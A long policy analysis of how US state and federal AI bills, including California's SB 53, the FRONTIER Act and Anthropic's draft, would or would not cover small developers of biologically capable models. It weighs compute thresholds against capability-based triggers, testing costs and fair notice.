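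Supporters of capability triggers say that screening is cheap and that most small models would never need further testing. The cost estimates support the first claim. The second depends on where the rule sets the cut-off, and Reflection's results cast doubt on it. All 13 open-weight models it compared on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test scored between 48% and 61%, while the reference score for experts is 31%. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, so even the lowest of the 13 scores was clearly above the expert score. One of the models was gpt-oss-120b, which no general compute threshold would have covered.

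A cut-off near the experts' score would therefore require a second test for all of these models and most products built on them, almost certainly including the fine-tuning startup's. Many smaller open-weight models would score lower than these leading ones, but a startup that sells laboratory assistance has good reason to start from a strong model. It would be better to base the cut-off on the score of a reference model that further tests had cleared, and to ask fine-tuners only whether they had raised the original model's score.

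Another reply is that a company selling a hazardous capability should bear the cost of testing it. This is fair once the hazard is established, because otherwise the public would be subsidising a dangerous product. It is less fair at the second test, where most of the companies paying would have harmless models. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, screening flagged 9 hazardous models and about 50 harmless ones. Red-teaming them all at $40,000 each would cost $2.3 million, 85% of it spent on harmless models.

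That total is also only slightly more than the price of one wet-laboratory trial. A government could pay for all the second tests in the example and charge the developers whose models turned out to be hazardous. Screening all 1,000 models would cost much more, about $31.5 million. If a filter first removed 90% of the harmless models and one hazardous one, screening the remaining 108 would cost $3.4 million.

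### Ways to reduce the bill

The cheapest option for the startup is to rely on tests of the original model and show only that its own training did not raise the score. If somebody had already red-teamed the original, the startup would save $40,000 per release. The law on children's products similarly lets a toymaker rely on a supplier's test of the paint instead of testing every finished toy.

This works only if the original developer has tested in the way the law requires and has shared the results. Reflection published a full set of biological results for Beam, but it tested the model with its refusals in place. The draft clause requires testers to remove safeguards. A developer in another country might publish nothing, and the startup could not force it to, so the authority would have to test popular open-weight models itself. One such test could serve hundreds of companies. This remedy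 would not help the genome-model company, because it trains its model from scratch.

Free public testing would help both companies. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already test models from leading developers, and METR suggests that such institutes could also run human trials. Capacity is the main limit. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside evaluators now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, and that several often share one connection with a usage cap. Institutes short of time would probably test frontier models first and make the startup wait.

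Evaluators should have less trouble getting access to small developers' models. They depend on companies' goodwill partly because the companies keep their strongest models on their own servers. The startup could give the authority a copy of its weights, and the authority could run as many tests as its own chips allowed.

Sharing test sets would spread the cost of writing the questions, and sharing results would save developers from repeating one another's work. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues for publishing detailed results in a common format, since companies, academics and auditors now often pay separately for the same runs. For hazardous biology, only the authority and approved testers should see the individual answers, and somebody would have to keep paying to replace any questions that leaked.

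The same article reports that developers can shrink question tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. However, cutting the 322-question virology test to 30 questions would widen the margin of error for a model scoring 52% from about 5 points to about 18. For a legal cut-off, the saving isn't worth the extra disputes this would cause, since the full test costs so little to run.

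Pooled funding suits human trials, which no small company could afford alone. The wet-laboratory trial already had several funders. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges support from the Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. METR notes that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. But everyone in that trial's AI group could use all the models, so it measured their combined effect. Testing whether the startup's own model helped would have required another group of about 77 people, adding some $380,000 if 60% of the trial's cost was fixed. Pooled trials are therefore better for checking what a given screening score means than for clearing individual products. Because the Forum's members are large AI companies, a trial used to decide legal duties should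 have public money and independent control.

Grants could cover the genome-model company's remaining costs. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends that funders of biological AI tools offer cheap or free computing to developers who properly control access to their models. That would help more with the cost of hosting a hazardous model than with the cost of testing whether a model is hazardous. A funder could add the $31,500 for screening to the same grant, but a company that relies on private investors might have no such funder.

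A statute could also cap what a small developer has to spend on testing. With a cap of 1% of the yearly budget, the startup would pay up to $50,000, which is more than a first screening test costs, and the genome-model company would pay up to $30,000, which is slightly less than the test costs. The authority would pay for anything beyond the cap, so it would have a reason not to order red-teaming unless the screening score justified it.

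## Making it possible to know in advance who is covered

With a cap on testing costs, a small company knows the most it will have to spend on tests, but not whether the heavier duties will apply to its model. It has to make most of its important decisions before any test result exists.

Suppose the genome-model company raises money in January, trains its model by May and tests it at the start of June. By then it has spent about $1.25 million, five months of its budget, and has promised investors a product. If the test shows that the law covers the model, the company can't get that money back. The large laboratory also gets its results late, but it has other models to sell and lawyers who already deal with regulators. The uncertainty can hurt the small company even if its model is harmless, because an investor in January can't rule out a bad result in June and may fund something else.

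### California's criteria for a predictable definition

The California Legislature has already written criteria for judging how predictable a definition is. Section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update three definitions in SB 53: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether people can tell that a definition applies to them before they start training or deploying a model, with a preference for definitions that let them tell earlier. It must also consider how simple the determination is and whether anyone besides the developer can verify it.

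The table applies these criteria to five possible triggers.

| Trigger | How early can a developer tell? | How simple is it? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training | Simple for a model trained from scratch | Often, if they know the model's size and training data or the chips used |
| Equivalence to a reference model | By forecast before training, by test afterwards | Moderate if the rule names the reference and the benchmarks | Yes, with access to both models or their scores |
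| Named hazardous capability | After extensive testing, and perhaps not even then | Difficult | Only experts can, and they may disagree |
| Result on a named test | After training but before release | Simple once the test and pass mark exist | Yes, with access to the model and the questions |
| Designation | When the authority decides | Simple afterwards, hard to predict beforehand | Yes, if the authority publishes its decision |

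Compute thresholds make it easiest for developers to know in advance whether they are covered. SB 53 covers even a person who "intends to use" enough computing power, so a developer can tell before training starts. Its revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a company knows on January 1 whether it will count as large for the next 12 months.

But a definition can meet all three of these criteria without picking out the dangerous models. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) suggests that policymakers also consider whether a definition tracks risk, resists circumvention and stays flexible. A FLOP count does poorly on all of these for biology. Drafters of a biological trigger should probably settle for letting developers know before release, rather than before training, whether a model is covered, and then try to make that determination as simple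 and checkable as possible.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* also requires alignment with any federal definition, as far as that suits the purposes of SB 53. Alignment matters to a small company because, if states set different triggers, the company would face a separate legal question in each state about the same model. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, similarly complained about fragmentation when it opposed two California auditing bills in 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported those bills but urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements.

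### The review due in January 2027

The Department of Technology invited comments on the three definitions and said it would review only those it received before June 1, 2026. The attack on Hugging Face in July and McCandlish's statement about the Claude models in December both came after that deadline. The department can still consider them because the statute tells it to assess "recent evidence".

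The department's report is due by January 1, 2027. The state's list of required reports showed no filing in August (State of California, *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), and the department does not appear to have published it by early December.

The report can do little to extend coverage to small but capable models, because the statute calls for definitions that apply to "foundation models at the frontier" and to developers at the frontier. The department could recommend a lower compute threshold or a different measure of the frontier, but a 12-person company with a genome model is outside the review.

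The department also can't change anything itself. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists replacing that power with an annual report among the changes that addressed opposition. A late text of SB 1047 from the California Legislature would have let an agency update the bill's definition every year with a board's approval. Developers usually get more warning of a new statute than of a new regulation, but a hazardous model can stay outside the law in the meantime.

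The law may change soon. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). A startup planning a model for 2027 can work out that SB 53 as it stands doesn't cover it, but it will still know little about the law that will apply when it releases the model.

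### Whose compute counts

Compute thresholds are also less certain than the table suggests when a company builds on someone else's model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks whether a developer that fine-tunes an open-weight model must count the compute used to train the original. Curl thinks SB 53 seems to require this, because it counts compute across pretraining, fine-tuning and other stages. Airbnb, for example, heavily uses Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. If a Qwen model were above the threshold and Airbnb fine-tuned it for customer service, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer.

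Airbnb has a decent argument that it is not a "frontier developer". The definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and a company that only fine-tunes a model has used a tiny fraction of 10^26 FLOP. A startup's lawyer could reasonably rely on those words, but no court seems to have ruled on them.

Even if everyone agreed to add the original compute, a fine-tuner might not know it. Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose the figure for Qwen. Suppose a startup downloads a model with 400 billion parameters whose developer hasn't said how much text it used. If the training data was 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

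6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP

With 45 trillion tokens, the total is 1.08×10^26 operations, just above California's threshold. Whether the startup is covered depends on a number that only another company knows and that the regulator can't check.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, makes it even harder for developers to know in advance whether a compute threshold covers them. Curl suggests that the department may need to count the stronger model's compute too, since otherwise a developer could avoid the threshold by distilling a large model into a small one and releasing only the small one. But the companies that sell access to the strongest models often keep their compute secret, so a developer who trained on those models' answers often couldn't calculate the total.

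Leaving out the original compute, however, could let companies that build products on open-weight models offer near-frontier capabilities with limited oversight. As a compromise, Curl proposes counting all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google but not Airbnb. This would not help the fine-tuning startup, because AI development is its only business.

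SB 1047's final rule was much easier to apply because a company could check it against its own invoices. From August 2024, anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model was not a "developer" under the bill, and no agency could change that figure. But at $2 an hour for an H100 chip, $10 million buys about 7×10^24 FLOP, 70 times what the startup used, and giving a model a dangerous biological ability might take far less. An exemption from biological duties should therefore also require that the company used no listed hazardous data.

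### Vague terms and fair notice

A capability trigger raises a different legal problem because a developer may not be able to tell from its wording what the law requires. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court explained that it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, because a business can read the rules beforehand and may be able to ask the regulator what they mean. It added that a vague law can be fairer if it applies only to people who act knowingly.

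Courts might therefore uphold a phrase like "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" in a statute with only civil penalties, especially if developers could get an official answer about their own models. But that would do little for a startup that can't afford the lawsuit. Curl expects that if officials leave courts to define such terms, companies will guess at their meaning, judges will disagree, and clarity will take years.

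Applying a changed standard to earlier conduct can also be unfair. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against two broadcasters because the regulator had tightened its indecency policy after the programmes aired. By the same reasoning, an authority that lowers a pass mark in June shouldn't use the new mark to punish a company for a release in March.

Drafters can remove some of the doubt by putting examples in the statute, which would help the startup more than another adjective would. SB 1047 did not count harm from public information, which left open whether a fact that only a specialist could find was public. The August amendments limited the exception to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, gives the kind of example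 that would help. He explains that harm would still count if a model combined obscure virology papers into help with a weapon.

### The incentive not to look

The law also has to specify what a developer must know before it has duties. If the duties apply only to developers that know their models are hazardous, developers have an incentive not to test them, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned.

Suppose the genome-model company thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is hazardous. Suppose also that a test would show whether it is, and that the duties would cost $500,000 if it is. Screening costs $31,500.

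expected cost of testing = $31,500 + (0.05 × $500,000) = $56,500

expected cost of not testing = $0

A company that cares about safety may test anyway, but it will be at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't.

A duty to screen removes the advantage by penalising the missing test, whether or not the model is hazardous. If the authority catches half of the companies that skip the test, a penalty above $113,000 makes testing the cheaper choice:

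0.5 × $113,000 = $56,500

A "should have known" standard penalises a company that didn't know about a hazard but would have known if it had taken reasonable care. The penalty applies only if the model really is hazardous and somebody finds out, so it has to be much larger to have the same effect:

0.05 × 0.5 × $2.26 million = $56,500

That is three quarters of the company's yearly budget. Raising the penalty further would do little, because a bankrupt company can't pay it. The authority would also find a missing test record much more easily than a hidden hazard, so the real difference is probably greater.

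A screening duty is the better main rule, and it gives developers more certainty because they can check their own records to see whether they have complied. A "should have known" standard is still useful for developers that test carelessly or ignore what they learn afterwards. The statute could make this standard predictable by listing the facts that count as a warning, such as training on the genomes of viruses that infect people, a written notice from the authority, or published evidence that the original model is hazardous. If none of these facts were present, a developer would not be liable under that standard for failing to investigate further.

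### Perjury in SB 1047

According to Legiplex, a site that tracks legislation, an early version of SB 1047 made developers decide before training whether they could claim its exemption for models shown to be harmless. Developers who claimed it had to certify the claim under penalty of perjury, so they faced the threat of criminal punishment while still uncertain about the model's abilities.

Y Combinator, which invests in startups, overstated the danger when it warned in 2024 that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Perjury in California means stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake isn't a crime. Few startups were likely to train a covered model, but the equivalence clause made it hard to be sure of that. A founder who signed a statement about a model that hadn't been trained yet would also have had to trust a prosecutor to recognise an honest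 mistake.

After an Assembly committee removed the exemption, developers still had to certify under penalty of perjury that they were complying with the bill. In August, Wiener changed these certifications to "statements of compliance", which didn't carry that penalty. Calvin points out that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency still applied. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, and required developers to record their tests before deployment instead of before training.

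A biological rule could still require sworn statements if they covered facts rather than forecasts. The genome-model company can safely swear that it trained only on crop genomes, but it can't know that nobody will ever find a dangerous use for the model.

### Abilities found or added after release

Someone may discover in 2028 that a model released in 2027 has a hazardous ability. If the developer did the required tests properly, the fair rule is that its duties begin when it learns of the discovery and that it faces no penalty for the release. It would then have to tell the authority and restrict the model where it still can. The drawback is that this rule would not deal with copies of an open-weight model, which would stay in circulation.

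If somebody else's fine-tuning added the ability, responsibility depends on how much the original model contributed. The August version of SB 1047 held developers responsible only for harm they caused or "materially enabled". Calvin explains that the original developer would not be liable if an attacker could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. New York's RAISE Act, as proposed, used a narrower test, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That wording suits small developers, but it would fit biological attacks poorly because they are improbable even when a model makes them much easier.

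These standards determine who pays after a disaster, but a developer can't learn from them beforehand which later modifications it has to test for. It can learn that from a published limit on fine-tuning, like the one in the draft clause. If the original developer finds no hazardous ability within that limit, and the startup later creates one by going beyond it or by adding new biological data, the startup should have the duties.

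### Giving developers an earlier answer

Drafters can make a capability trigger more predictable in several ways, but each leaves some hazardous models uncovered, at least for a while.

The simplest way to let developers know in advance whether they are covered is to publish a list of tests and pass marks. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a plan for a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems. Each standard would list the law and type of system it applied to and the dates it was adopted and last revised, and the commission would review the standards at least yearly. According to the Office of Senator McNerney, the law Newsom signed in September 2026 is a voluntary framework under a different state agency, but the format would work well for a binding biological rule. Regulators could publish each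 test's name and pass mark while keeping the questions secret.

The list would miss any hazard that its tests don't measure. If the authority revised it once a year, and a developer could rely for 12 months on the version in force when training began, a newly discovered hazard could stay outside the rule for almost two years. An emergency power to add a test would shorten that gap, but developers would be less able to count on the 12 months. They also can't rely on the list until it exists. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would have a new commission set the capability threshold. The measure's separate thresholds for valuation, capital raised or spending would have let small companies know immediately that they were exempt, but would also have exempted any dangerous models they developed.

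An advance ruling tells a company how the rules apply to a specific model. The US tax authority issues private letter rulings, which generally bind the authority if the taxpayer described the facts accurately. The genome-model company could submit its list of training data before buying computing time and get a yes or no on screening within 30 days. The startup could ask whether it may rely on the original developer's tests. A ruling based on a forecast will sometimes protect a model that turns out to be hazardous, so it should expire after a year or when new evidence appears, and the developer should not be penalized for the time before it expired. The tax authority's fees can run to tens of thousands of dollars, which would deter small developers, so they should pay nothing.

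Safe harbours protect a developer that has taken a stated set of steps, but people disagree about how much protection they should give. An early version of SB 813 gave developers a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage if a designated private body had certified the model, except in cases of intentional misconduct. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity discourages developers from taking care and leaves injured people to bear the loss. It also pointed out that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

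According to BillTrack50, by May 2025 California's Senate Bill 813 gave developers of certified models only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* supported limited protection for developers who make a genuine, documented effort to meet outside standards. Arnold and colleagues call safe harbours that limit ordinary liability "a risky bet" while the size of the risks is uncertain and nobody has found reliable protections.

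Their worry is especially strong in biology, where a model can pass the available tests and still be dangerous. A narrower safe harbour would protect a developer from the regulator's penalties but not from victims' lawsuits. Similarly, SB 53 doesn't treat a statement as false or misleading if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The narrower safe harbour would reassure the startup less than full immunity would, but it would still give the startup a good reason to test thoroughly.

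Designation can be fair to a developer if the authority first explains its evidence, allows time for a reply and accepts an appeal to an independent body. The model may remain available during the weeks this takes, so the authority should be able to pause an open-weight release while it decides. Publishing the decision also shows attackers which model to download, so if the model is already in circulation, the authority may need to notify the developer and the companies that host copies before it tells the public, even though this leaves other fine-tuners uncertain for longer.

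Grace periods give a newly covered company time to comply. A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would give developers six months from enactment to engage an independent evaluator. Six months is reasonable for hiring an auditor or writing a safety policy, and a 12-person company may need all of it. It is too long for a duty to withhold the weights of a model that has just failed its second test, because the company could publish them on the first day of the grace period.

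## Applying the tests to actual laws and bills

Three US states have enacted laws on frontier AI, and several federal bills have appeared in 2026. None of them clearly covers the fine-tuning startup or the genome-model company. A reviewer can see why by asking what triggers the duties in each text, whether a model below the compute threshold can qualify through its capabilities, who decides, and what the text requires for a model that could help with a biological weapon.

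### The state laws

California's SB 53 uses only compute and revenue tests, so it does not cover an equally capable model whose compute falls below the threshold. Developers apply the tests themselves, although the Attorney General could later dispute their calculations.

Biological weapons come up only after that, as one of the catastrophic risks that large developers must assess. If the startup published a trial showing that its model helped novices grow a dangerous virus, it would still have no duties under SB 53.

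As amended, New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach, so the results for the three companies should be the same. The original version came slightly closer to covering small capable models because of its distillation clause.

The third law is Illinois's SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) groups them as "frontier developer laws". That label suggests that SB 315 also selects developers by the size of their training runs or their business, which would exclude both small companies. The Illinois entries in the table below rely on this inference, so they are less certain than the Californian ones.

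California's AB 2013 requires model developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) notes that the law has no size threshold and lists it among the state laws that a federal draft would override. AB 2013 isn't about biological misuse, and a high-level summary might not reveal whether a model learned from the genomes of human viruses. But it is a useful precedent for the data filter discussed earlier, because it shows that a legislature can ask developers of every size what they trained on.

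### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes most of its coverage rule from California law. Under the bill, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The bill defines a foundation model by its broad training data, general output and adaptability to many tasks.

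That wording probably excludes a genome model, but its developer couldn't be certain. Evo 2's developers call it a biological foundation model, and it can be adapted to many tasks within biology. The uncertainty doesn't matter for the genome-model company, because its model used one five-thousandth of the threshold compute.

The startup is also well below the threshold. If it switched to an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, it would have the same problem as Airbnb under SB 53. The bill counts modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and it defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A lawyer could argue either way about whether fine-tuning alone counts as having "trained" such a model.

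The bill then sorts frontier developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

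The large laboratory earns $5 billion a year, so over three years it should pass both revenue tests, and its tier then depends on its spending. To be "very large" it must have spent an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, two thirds of its current revenue. Each tier requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its model was.

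The bill includes a capability test, but the test doesn't affect which models are covered. A large developer must publish a framework that sets out its risk thresholds and how it assesses whether each model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". The framework need only cover the developer's frontier models. If most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as McCandlish disclosed, Anthropic could leave most of them out. The large laboratory could also leave out a small model distilled from its biggest one, even if the small model was nearly as good at biology.

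The bill also builds the compute threshold into its definition of "catastrophic risk", which must come from a frontier developer's work on a frontier model. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is one that is present or impending. If the genome-model company's product could design a new human virus, that danger would not be a catastrophic risk under the Act, so any emergency power that depended on that term could not be used against it.

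For models above the threshold, the biological part of the bill's definition refers to weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", whereas SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance". The bill keeps SB 53's exclusion for public information and, as in SB 53, it is unclear whether that exclusion covers tutoring based on public papers.

### Three newer federal bills

Trahan has since released a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal partner. In early December 2026, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act.

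*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act, that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet safety standards set by the government. MONITOR would require a licence before release, with independent organisations doing the assessments. The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but has no binding federal safety standards.

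The sponsors' descriptions are clearer about these powers than about which companies would be subject to them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes duties for "frontier labs" and "frontier models", along with emergency authority to stop "dangerous models". In context, "dangerous models" more likely means dangerous frontier models. If it meant any dangerous model, the authority would be a kind of capability-based trigger, though only for emergencies. The use of stationed government evaluators also suggests a focus on large companies, since placing them in a 20-person company would make little sense.

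Jacobs describes the bill as built to adapt as technology changes. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so it would need to adapt. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a developer would by then need about a fifth as much, and any FLOP figure in the statute would be out of date before the main duties began.

Schiff's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, describes MONITOR's target as the "most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development. In biology, a model can be years behind the frontier and still be dangerous, so a statutory definition that required both qualities would leave out the startup and the genome-model company, while one that required either might include them.

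The choice of trigger matters more in a licensing law than in a transparency law. A small company that misjudged a vague definition under a transparency law such as SB 53 might fail to publish a report. Under a licensing law, the same mistake might lead it to release a model illegally or wait months for a licence it didn't need.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's leaked bill is based on the policy framework the company published in June. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

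According to 虎嗅网's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), a Chinese business analysis, the framework covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. Because spending alone can satisfy the financial test, the framework can cover rich laboratories without customers, which FRONTIER leaves out. The analysis lists five qualifying companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

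24/7 Wall St. reproduced David Sacks's prediction that the draft would cover most of Silicon Valley. Unless the draft dropped the framework's financial test, that prediction is badly exaggerated, because few startups have half a billion dollars in AI revenue.

The startup would be exempt on both compute and revenue. Its model's total compute is 19% below 10^25 FLOP, and its whole yearly budget is 1% of the revenue threshold. If it moved to a newer base model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP, it could lose the compute exemption but would keep the revenue exemption.

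Biological weapons are one of three sources of danger that could justify blocking a model under the draft. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Anthropic has promised changes after criticism from safety advocates, but the coverage rule may well stay as it is, because the wording that Cimino called imprecise concerned which state laws the bill would override.

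### Federal testing before release

The federal government already tests some models before their release. This began under agreements between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and developers that chose to take part, but it now seems less voluntary. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They think MONITOR's licences would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

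It isn't clear which companies count as "frontier developers" under this informal system, so officials could in principle ask for any model that worried them, including a small one. That flexibility is close to what supporters of capability triggers want, and the government's intervention over Anthropic's Fable model showed how quickly officials can act on a particular fear. But the system depends on officials already knowing which models to worry about. They are unlikely to hear of a genome model from a 12-person company before its release, and no written rule requires the company to come forward.

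### How the three companies fare

The table shows each company's result and the words or figures that decide it. The entries for Anthropic's draft assume that it kept the framework's coverage rule.

| Law or proposal | Large laboratory | Fine-tuning startup | Genome-model company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Covered: more than 10^26 FLOP and $500 million | Not covered: 8.1×10^24 FLOP | Not covered: 2×10^22 FLOP, and probably not a "foundation model" |
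| New York RAISE Act, amended | Covered: California's tests | Not covered: too little compute and revenue | Not covered: too little compute and revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably covered: "frontier developer" | Unclear, probably not | Unclear, probably not |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Covered: more than 10^26 FLOP; spending decides the tier | Not covered: below 10^26 FLOP | Not covered: below 10^26 FLOP, and probably lacks "generality of output" |
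| FRONTIER Act, revised | Probably covered: "advanced AI" | Unclear, probably not | Unclear, probably not |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably covered: "frontier labs" | Unclear, probably not | Unclear, probably not |
| MONITOR Act | Probably covered: "most advanced" | Unclear: might turn on "most dangerous" | Unclear: might turn on "most dangerous" |
| Anthropic's draft | Covered: more than 10^25 FLOP and $500 million | Not covered: below both figures | Not covered: below both figures |
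| Federal testing before release | Probably covered: "frontier developers" | Unclear: officials' discretion | Unclear: officials' discretion |

Several of these exclusions are deliberate. California's legislature chose to exclude, for now, smaller companies behind the frontier. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of FRONTIER, praising the bill for "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the top. Anthropic's framework uses its money test to exclude smaller companies too.

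That is a defensible choice for catching the first model with a new dangerous ability, but it leaves out small companies that could later match that ability for a few million dollars.

The genome-model company's exclusion looks more like an accident. "Foundation model" is a sensible term for a law about general-purpose AI, and there is no sign in FRONTIER's definitions that its drafters considered specialised biological models and decided they were safe. A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders would still catch some misuse of such a model, but the duty would fall on the suppliers rather than the model's developer.

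SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act might let the Commerce Department decide what counts as frontier, or their definitions might contain fixed numbers.

### Whether a state could fill the gap

A state could write its own biological trigger for small developers, but some federal proposals might override it. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and Obernolte released in June before introducing FRONTIER, would block certain state laws for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the block as applying to laws that specifically regulate AI model development. A state rule requiring biological tests before release would very likely be one of them. At the eight-month halving rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 23-fold over those three years.

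FRONTIER as introduced and Anthropic's draft are narrower. Hashim describes both as overriding state laws that seek to govern "frontier AI". A state rule about genome models and modified open-weight models might survive, because those aren't frontier models under the federal definition. The developer of such a model would then have an incentive to argue in court that it was a frontier model, so that federal law would override the state rule.

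The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could add its own biological rule if one of the bills passed.

### Whether an agency could add a capability trigger

As introduced, FRONTIER would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the compute and money thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider at least every two years whether an increase was warranted.

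The Under Secretary could only leave a compute threshold unchanged or make it less strict. This fits badly with the criteria in the same subsection, which require thresholds that include the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and exclude the others, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower a compute threshold.

Changing "increase" to "adjust" would be an easy improvement but would not produce a capability-based trigger, because the regulator would still be choosing a quantity of compute. The threshold would have to fall 5,000-fold to include the genome-model company, to a level that anyone with $28,000 could reach. Even then, the company could argue that its product wasn't a foundation model.

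A legislator who wanted a capability route in FRONTIER would need to add one expressly, for example:

> "Frontier model" also means any artificial intelligence model, whatever its training data or computing power, that the Under Secretary finds to have hazardous biological capability.

Other parts of the bill would have to change with it. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to the compute threshold, so without a change it would exclude the company that made the designated model. The duties to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit apply only to large developers, so a startup with a designated model would be in the lowest tier. That might be right for a company with a $5 million budget, but the bill would then need to give it a few specific duties, such as protecting the weights and delaying an open-weight release.

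Designation should also be quicker than the bill's procedure for changing thresholds. A new threshold requires a formal rule and can't take effect until at least 180 days after its final publication. Thousands of people could download a dangerous open-weight model in that time.

Under a 2025 federal bill, the Secretary of Energy could have proposed a new definition to replace the bill's compute-based one, but Congress would have had to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Secretary could presumably have proposed a capability-based definition, which FRONTIER's Under Secretary could not. But a joint resolution is still legislation, so the agency could not have adopted such a trigger alone.

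Reviewers of SAFE and MONITOR should check whether the regulator has power over the definition of who is covered as well as over the duties, because the two powers are easy to confuse. Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. This is a strong capability-based duty, but it applies only to companies that the Act already covers. FRONTIER's Under Secretary could likewise set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, perhaps including a biological test, but the startup would still not have to write a framework.

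California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. Anthropic's draft seems unlikely to help either, since Hashim finds that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

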